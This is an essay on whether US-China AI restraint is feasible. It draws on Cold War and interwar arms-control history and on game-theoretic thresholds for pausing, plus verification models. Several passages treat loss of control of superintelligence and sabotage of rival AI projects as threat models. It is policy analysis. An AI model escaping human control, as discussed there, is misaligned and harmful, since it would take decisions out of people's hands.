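The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the best-known example for people who think a crisis can push rivals to accept limits. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962, and they signed the treaty about nine months later. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that the crisis left President John F. Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any other president Seaborg had known. Burr and Montford (2003) also conclude, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, that the crisis made both sides more interested in a treaty.

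But the two governments had already been negotiating for years. Public alarm about fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened that October, and all three soon stopped testing.

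By the spring of 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, and temporarily halt those too. Their leaders still had to settle how long the halt would last and how many inspections each country would allow.

Other crises then worsened relations between the two countries. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, classes the testing halt as a success that turned into a failure. The problems he lists in the talks include doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and a wish to win over public opinion. The nuclear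 powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

The Cuban crisis did not settle the dispute over underground tests either. American officials believed that distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They had first asked for 20 inspections a year and later for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and would not go higher. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that he thought more would amount to spying. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The US arms control agency's history, in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025),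 concludes that the disagreement over inspections made a complete ban impossible in 1963.

Negotiators avoided the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The United States had suggested a treaty of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the Cuban missile crisis. By that summer he and Kennedy had exchanged secret messages, Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired, and the Soviet quarrel with China was getting worse. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing.

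The crisis was therefore probably one cause among several. It helped revive an existing offer, but the two sides still disagreed about inspection. They settled on the agreement that was easiest to check rather than the one that would have done most to slow the arms race. The agreement greatly reduced fallout, but underground testing became routine and both countries continued to develop new weapons.

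In the other cases, crises did not consistently lead to agreements. SALT followed no emergency comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and tension between the superpowers rose sharply, but the INF talks collapsed that November. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, which probably added urgency to the Montreal talks, but governments had already signed a framework convention two months earlier. The Cuban missile crisis alone is therefore not enough evidence that an AI agreement needs a disaster first.

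### Does parity produce agreement?

Another common lesson is that rivals agree to limits once they are roughly equal. The Baruch Plan seems to support this. Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect nuclear sites, and the United States would give up its bombs in stages as those controls came into force.

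The Baruch Plan grew out of an earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which did not discuss penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Baruch insisted that violations be punished immediately and that no country be able to block the punishment with its Security Council veto.

The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and have the bombs abolished first. Its negotiators argued that the talks could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to pressure other countries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Harry Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that Moscow could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten commission members voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and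 Poland abstained. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the report's adoption, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

SALT took place in very different circumstances. In 1967, when the United States still had far more long-range missiles, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected an American suggestion to limit missile defences. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, and its leaders signed the ABM Treaty. Garwin (1973), in *Future Forces and Future Policies*, describes the treaty as recognising the technical reality that neither country could protect its population from a missile attack. He argued that spending more on defences would have been counterproductive as well as wasteful.

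But even in 1972, people disagreed about whether the two sides were equal. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics would accuse the agreement of ratifying Soviet superiority, because the Soviet Union could catch up in missiles that carried several warheads while the United States could not catch up in the number of missiles. Each side was ahead in one respect, but their shared inability to win a nuclear war probably mattered more than an exact balance.

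Three of the other agreements also show that rivals do not need to be equal to accept limits. The naval treaty gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

Whether a state expected to catch up or fall behind may explain better than parity does why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and Japan accepted the naval treaty. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Moscow had reason to refuse a plan that would have stopped it before it caught up. Japan expected to fall further behind if the naval race continued, so even an unequal limit protected it. Katō told his colleagues that keeping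 the stronger powers tied to the ratio was to Japan's advantage.

If the same reasoning applied to AI, China would be more likely to accept a limit that preserved an American lead if it expected that lead to grow than if it expected to catch up soon. But the two historical cases differ in other ways, including the Baruch Plan's demands for inspectors and for giving up the veto, so they cannot show that expectations decided the outcome.

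Unequal powers may also find it easier to restrict others than themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites earlier work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the failed Baruch Plan with the relatively successful 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. McDonnell traces that treaty to a bargain between 1964 and 1966 in which Washington and Moscow settled how NATO could share nuclear arms without giving West Germany its own. Both powers wanted to prevent a nuclear-armed West Germany, and neither had to give up an existing weapon. The 2025 paper also reports Boudreaux's view that a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

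### How long agreements took

Formal talks lasted between 12 days and six years, but the quickest ones relied on earlier work. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had prepared his naval plan in secret. He opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by naming the ships each country should scrap, and the parties signed a modified version of the plan 12 weeks later. The 12 days of final test-ban talks in Moscow came after nearly five years of argument about verification. The Montreal negotiators built on the 1985 convention, and the INF Treaty followed the basic idea Reagan proposed in 1981.

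Talks took longer when more was left to settle. SALT I took two and a half years. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This history gives some support to MIRI's approach of preparing a text in advance, although the Acheson-Lilienthal report shows that a detailed draft cannot make unwilling rivals agree.

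Negotiators also saved time by choosing limits they could verify. For SALT, researchers looked for methods that did not require access to the other side's territory. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each country would rely on its own means of observation, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

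But when limits are narrow, competition can move to whatever they leave out. After 1922, Japan built faster and more heavily armed cruisers to substitute for battleships. The test ban moved testing underground, and SALT I left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile. Finke sees the same kind of gap in a cap on training computation.

The agreements also differ in how long they lasted. Japan abandoned the naval system in the 1930s. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of violating it. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol remain in force. Parties to the test ban could still test underground, and parties to the Montreal Protocol could switch to substitute chemicals. These alternatives may have made it easier to keep complying.

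### What six cases can show

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, warns that they can provide "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument". Six cases are enough to reject a claim that agreement always requires a crisis or parity, but they cannot show how often agreement follows when those conditions are present, or which of several causes mattered most.

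Lists of famous cases also contain too many successes, because people remember treaties better than proposals that went nowhere. McDonnell tried to correct for this by studying failures as well, including President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. Moscow rejected it within two weeks. McDonnell concludes from this case, the testing halt and the bargain over NATO that cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain much advantage over the other, leaders think long term and cheating is hard to hide. But he studied only three cases, all involving Washington and Moscow.

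The six cases are also not independent. The United States took part in all of them and the Soviet Union in most, and later negotiators learned from earlier attempts. Some of the answers in the table also depend on judgement. For example, if a severe recession counts as a crisis, the naval treaty supports the crisis lesson.

Treating leaders' signatures as evidence that they had stopped expecting to win would repeat the circular reasoning that critics find in ripeness theory. The naval case is stronger evidence because Lloyd George expressed his fears about a naval race with the United States almost a year before the conference opened.

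### Where AI differs

Stopping the battleship race saved governments money, whereas stopping frontier AI would mean giving up products that companies expect to sell and that governments expect to strengthen their economies. The economic pressure that helped produce the naval treaty now works against an AI agreement. That could change if investors or taxpayers no longer wanted to bear the expense of AI.

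Private companies also play a much larger role in AI than in nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments build and guard nuclear weapons, whereas the US military now depends heavily on civilian technology. Strict safety rules could slow the companies that Washington relies on to stay ahead. Countries can still accept limits on technology with civilian uses, and nearly all have accepted inspections of their nuclear energy facilities. But those inspections let them keep producing electricity, while a moratorium would stop AI developers from building their next models.

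The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent because it restricted a profitable civilian product made by private firms. It also penalized countries that refused to join by restricting trade with them. However, CFC producers could switch to other chemicals and keep most of their customers. AI companies could continue to sell existing models under a moratorium, but they have no obvious substitute for a more capable one. They would also give up a possible first-mover advantage, which nobody expected from a better refrigerant.

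AI also changes faster than most of the technologies these agreements covered. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference after eight years to consider whether new technology required changing its terms. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company could catch up in about a fifth of the time it took to negotiate SALT I.

Governments' views of AI can also change while they negotiate. Leicht gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed when AI became a prominent political issue. He recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt separately in an emergency. The test ban is a useful model because negotiators finished it quickly by dropping the part they could not agree on. An AI agreement might similarly limit large training runs first and leave smaller experiments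 for later, although that would help only if the main danger did not come from the smaller experiments.

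## How costly must racing look before restraint pays?

In 1922 Japan settled for a smaller fleet because it expected an unrestrained naval race to leave it worse off. A government would make a similar choice about AI only if racing looked worse than holding back. Several game-theoretic models each give a threshold for how bad racing must be before two self-interested countries can keep a promise of restraint. These thresholds show which beliefs a government would have to change, and by how much, but they are not forecasts because nobody can measure the inputs yet.

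The founding model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams competing to build AI first choose how many precautions to take. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it showed that competition leads teams to skimp on safety and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. In this model, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the value of winning. Later models removed that limit, which gives rivals a stronger reason to hold back.

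### The threshold in RAND's model

In the two earlier tables, restraint became stable when the shared cost of racing, *c*, rose from 0.8 to 2. The exact threshold follows from Abraham and colleagues' payoffs.

Suppose State 2 holds back. Subtracting State 1's payoff for holding back too from its payoff for racing alone shows that racing gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. Holding back is therefore better when

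*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is the value of a head start. Racing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − *x*, and the first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, is how much better it is to finish first. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, racing alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of gaining an advantage worth 6, so the threshold is 1.2.

The threshold applies only if State 2 holds back. If State 2 races, State 1 bears *c* whether or not it races too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

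A country above the threshold needs a level of confidence in its rival equal to the threshold divided by the cost, *c*. That is 92% when *c* is 1.3, 60% when *c* is 2 (the earlier figure), and 20% when *c* is 6. Greater fear therefore keeps helping well above the threshold, because each country can tolerate more doubt about the other.

*c* is the extra harm from racing, compared with developing the same technology more carefully, not the total danger of AI. A leader who thinks superintelligence would escape control at any speed therefore has a low *c*, even if that leader is very frightened of it. Such a leader would want nobody to build it, but the model leaves out that option, because in it one of the two countries always succeeds.

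People also disagree about whether speed adds to the danger. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might then be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI becomes more capable. A government that agreed with Kreps could set *c* close to zero.

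### As the decisive system gets closer

Countries do not choose once and then wait. In a second version of the model, they choose again in every round. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*, and in the meantime countries earn returns from the AI they already have. Each gets *C* per round if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets *F*. If each country picks one policy and sticks to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

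((1 − *p*)/*p*) · [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The term in brackets is the temptation to race in the one-shot game, which is 0.4 when *c* is 0.8 and −0.8 when *c* is 2. The fraction in front is the odds that AGI arrives in this round. The right-hand side is the payoff from restraint minus the payoff from racing in the meantime.

| | AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round (*p* = 0.9) | AGI has a 50% chance (*p* = 0.5) |
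|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.8 | Restraint must earn at least 0.04 more per round | Restraint must earn at least 0.4 more |
| *c* = 2 | Restraint holds even if racing earns up to 0.09 more | Restraint holds even if racing earns up to 0.8 more |

Moving from a 10% to a 50% chance multiplies the numbers in both rows by nine, so the existing incentive to race or to hold back grows stronger as AGI approaches. Suppose careful development earns 0.1 more per round because customers trust it. Two countries that put the cost of racing at 0.8 could keep an agreement while AGI was distant, but it would fail as AGI came near. Suppose instead that racing earns 0.3 more per round because it produces better products. Two countries that put the cost at 2 would then race at first but accept restraint as AGI came near.

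The second example may be closer to the present, since new models bring in revenue long before anyone builds a decisive system. If so, even governments that fear the outcome might not find restraint worthwhile until late in the race. That delay would be a problem because Scher and colleagues expect limits to become harder to verify as AI hardware spreads.

The model keeps *p* fixed, so the table compares two different games rather than stages of one game. A government that expected an agreement to collapse near the end might see less reason to honour it now.

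Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that can retaliate. Both hold back until one races, after which both race permanently. If returns before AGI arrives don't depend on whether anyone races, the condition for lasting restraint simplifies to *c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With the same numbers, the threshold falls from 1.2 to 0.12 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and to 0.6 when it has a 50% chance. Countries that put the cost at 0.8 would break their promise in the one-shot game but keep it in both of these cases.

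The threat of retaliation works because a country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but the race it has started will cost it *c* no matter when AGI arrives. Deterrence weakens as AGI gets closer. Once the chance of arrival passes two-thirds per round, a cost of 0.8 is no longer enough to deter cheating. Retaliation also requires each country to notice that the other has started racing.

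### How a lead changes who wants to pause

The two countries in RAND's model are identical, but in a real race one is usually ahead. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They use five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, with 0 meaning parity.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
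- *L* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale. (The paper calls it *C*, a letter that already has another meaning in RAND's model.)
- σ measures how far the result depends on something other than the lead. The smaller it is, the more surely the country that is ahead wins.
- *s* is the probability that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

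In this model, the danger depends on whether the winner paused. A country that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, so a unilateral pause reduces the risk to everyone and can be worthwhile, though it never is in RAND's model.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by *e*^((1 − *s*)/σ), which is about 4.5 when *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. If neither country starts ahead, racing alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

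Each country has two thresholds. Let *R* be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the country does better to pause too when

*L* > (*W*/(1 − *s*)) · (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) · *R* − 1.

If the rival races, the country does better to pause anyway when

*L* > (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) · (*e*^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) · *R* − 1.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), these become 5.18*R* − 1 and 19.73*R* − 1. At parity *R* is 0.5, so mutual pausing is stable once *L* exceeds about 1.59, and pausing alone is better than racing once *L* exceeds about 8.86. A government that considered catastrophe two or three times as bad as victory is good would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same, but would not pause alone.

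Applying both formulas to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds, which divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In *safe harmony*, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. In *trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In *preemption*, only mutual racing is stable. In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows how large *L* must be for each country to pause as the lead grows, and what happens if *L* stays at 2.

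| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Leader joins a pause | Laggard joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses alone | Stable outcome when *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 | Both pause, or both race (trust) |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 | Both race (preemption) |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any value | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 | Leader pauses, laggard races (subversion) |

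At a lead of 0.1, the laggard would have a 27% chance of winning if both paused. Racing alone would raise that to 62%, so it races. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but its lead is too small to let a racing laggard gain on it, so it races too. At a lead of 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard's chance of winning then rises from 12% to 38%, but the leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6% instead of 15%.

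With *L* at 2, a very small lead is enough to break up a mutual pause. The leader's chance of winning only has to rise from 50% to 58%. Historical rivals did not need to be equal to accept limits, but in this model near-equality makes a pause possible at a lower level of fear.

The one advantage of a large lead is that it can make trust unnecessary. If *L* rises to 4, countries at parity might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. When *L* is above about 4.2, a mutual pause is stable at any lead.

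The threshold for a mutual pause at parity also depends on the other inputs. It drops from 1.59 to 0.81 if *W* falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefit. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers it to 0.76, because cutting corners no longer improves a country's chances as much. The parameter σ measures doubt about which country will win. Roussel and colleagues interpret it partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two countries always wins in their equations.

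### Where the numbers come from

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk as a figure between the lower and higher estimates in surveys of experts, which they acknowledged are very uncertain. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%.

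Survey respondents estimated how likely AI is to go badly, but the model requires an estimate of how much likelier a catastrophe becomes if a country races. This figure greatly affects the threshold for a mutual pause at parity, which rises from 1.59 to 2.93 with a 5% risk and falls to 0.58 with a 30% risk.

The threshold for pausing alone moves in the opposite direction, rising from 5.2 at a 5% risk to 21.3 at 30%, because *s* sets both the danger of racing and its speed. In this model, a country that accepts more danger also goes faster, which makes it harder to pause while a rival races. In reality, some precautions may barely slow a developer down, and some reckless choices may save it little time.

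More strangely, one country still wins after both pause. The winner receives a safe superintelligence worth 1, and the leader is more likely to win. "Pause" therefore describes careful development better than a moratorium. This affects the result, since the laggard rejects a pause largely because the leader would probably win at the end of it.

Suppose instead that a mutual pause preserves the status quo, which each country values at 0.5, with the lead still at 0.2 and *L* at 2. The laggard would get 0.21 by racing alone, so it prefers the pause. The leader would get 0.53, so it is now the one tempted to break the agreement. Japan's position in 1922 was closer to this case. Whether Washington or Beijing would be more reluctant may therefore depend on whether the proposal is to proceed carefully or to stop.

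*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, does treat restraint as a real halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one builds it alone, it either wins or loses control. Holding back alongside a rival that does the same is then better whenever the chance of losing control is higher than

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe).

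If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, its chance must exceed 50% for restraint to be the better choice. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a pause makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a country that has stopped building AGI has no way to retaliate. Ash's point explains why a country would not want to stop alone, but it does not show that a country would cheat on a rival that had also stopped.

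At a 15% risk, the essay's formula requires the catastrophe to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues' figure at parity is 1.59. Much of the difference comes from what they count as a pause. A real halt gives up the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasts, so sustaining it takes more fear of catastrophe. One reader of the essay added that individual leaders might weigh those benefits very differently from a state, since superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

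### How large is the prize?

In both models, the threshold rises with the advantage of being first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention, so estimates of this advantage rest mainly on argument.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a huge first-mover advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. He compares the advantage from superintelligence to the technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years that the United States and its allies had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. They destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead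 of one to three years could be equally decisive.

He thinks this would apply even against nuclear powers. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice, and the country behind might never catch up. He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful", since any government that took the danger seriously would also see what it could gain by breaking out of it. When the manuscript appeared, Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

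The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade. AI would change this only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

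Fearon thinks neither a successful disarming strike nor an excellent missile shield is likely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even against an excellent missile shield, a country could smuggle bombs in or deliver them by underwater drone. He concludes that the first country to build AGI would gain only limited power to coerce another nuclear state, and that there is less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will build it first.

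Fearon is more convincing about short leads. Many of the weapons Aschenbrenner describes need factories as well as ideas, and his case for a lead of months depends mostly on hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons. A leader would have to risk several cities on an untested plan. Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if we assume any capability is possible, we can't assess any policy. That is a reasonable rule for planning, but it doesn't show that surprises won't happen.

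Fearon's argument also covers only part of what a country could gain from winning the AI race. A country that could not conquer its rival might still win markets, set technical standards and gain an edge in conventional war. And governments act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

If Fearon is right, restraint becomes much easier to sustain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, once *W* falls below about 0.39, a mutual pause at parity is stable even when *L* is zero. Fearon's argument lowers the prize more than the danger, because he still expects advanced AI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing that, although monitoring would be difficult.

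The gap between first and second place may also be small for economic reasons. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use afterwards. This would raise *B* in RAND's model. If *B* rose from 4 to 7, the threshold would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and countries that put the cost of racing at 0.8 would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

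Governments could try to narrow that gap. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. They do not present this as a way to slow AI down, but a country that can survive coming second has less to gain from cheating on a limit.

To address the danger of racing, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a large lead and use some of it for safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let them delay for six months at a critical point, while a two-month lead would not. The subversion world gives this some support, since a leader that is far enough ahead pauses even while the laggard races. But in the same model, a smaller lead makes both countries race when equals might have paused. A country trying to build a large lead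 must first hold a smaller one, and its rival may speed up in response.

### When winning is dangerous too

Fearon makes restraint look easier by treating the prize for winning as smaller. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the prize is as large as Aschenbrenner says, but claim that its size makes racing a worse idea.

They give three reasons. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled such a system could use it to seize power at home, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

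The loss-of-control argument depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so only a very rapid jump could produce a decisive military advantage. But a rapid jump would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the AI.

This challenges an assumption in RAND's model, that the cost of racing, *c*, does not depend on the first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that linking the two could change the result. If the advantage doubled from 6 to 12 while *x* stayed at 0.3, the threshold would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, and countries that put the cost of racing at 2 would again face a prisoner's dilemma. They would escape it only if the larger advantage also raised *c* above 2.4. Katzke and Futerman are in effect claiming that the cost rises at least that quickly.

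They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with simple payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could make an agreement possible even if it is far from perfect.

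The 11% depends on payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice. Its willingness to stop would then depend mainly on what it expected China to do.

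They also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would value winning more. An authoritarian government would worry less about the threat to democracy, although its leaders might fear that whoever ran the AI project would overthrow them. Grace (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI as a Trojan horse race* without relying on military theory, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for a country even on selfish grounds.

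Others accept that racing is dangerous but expect it to happen anyway. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. This corresponds to the preemption world. The position is coherent if the winner's advantage is nearly total and the feared catastrophe is not much worse than defeat. It is harder to defend if the catastrophe is extinction, since that would include defeat.

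None of these models lets a country interfere with its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on that possibility. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In RAND's first model, such a threat would make racing alone less rewarding. If it cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 70% to 60%, the threshold would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

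In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models sabotage as a realistic option for the United States and China. In his basic game, both countries would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. His result for repeated play is less hopeful than that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that the threat of future racing can keep countries cooperating. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

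In both RAND models, a shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate. But in Root's model, two governments that agreed to slow down could still have reason to sabotage each other's laboratories, and a country under attack might conclude that the agreement had already failed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. On Root's account, that restraint would have to cover sabotage as well as training.

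## What makes an agreement look feasible?

A government can fear the AI race and still refuse to stop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking what AI clusters do, quotes US Vice President J. D. Vance, who was asked about a pause in dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might carry on. A government in this position will see an agreement as feasible only if it believes that it would catch cheating in time to respond, and that inspections would not give its rival secrets worth more than the agreement.

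### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that these two needs often conflict. States usually say they are reluctant to disarm because they fear secret cheating, though a state could prove its own compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspectors learn too much. For example, someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

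In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. A deal has to be transparent enough that the second state would probably detect cheating, and secure enough that what it learns does not give it a large military advantage. If no level of inspection achieves both, the two states will keep arming even though a limit would leave each better off.

Some deals can rely on satellites and spies alone. Ignoring a small discount for later payoffs, the state that could arm keeps its word when

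[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt.
- *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race or a war. They can use it to reward compliance.
- *G* is what the cheating state gains from success, compared with its position after the deal collapses.
- *k* is the cost of the attempt.

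The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation. Suppose λ = 0.1, *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least 33%. If the gain from cheating doubles to 20, the chance must be at least 89%. If instead the saving from avoiding a race doubles to 4, 11% is enough. Fear of racing can therefore make up for some weakness in verification, but a large first-mover advantage requires much stronger verification.

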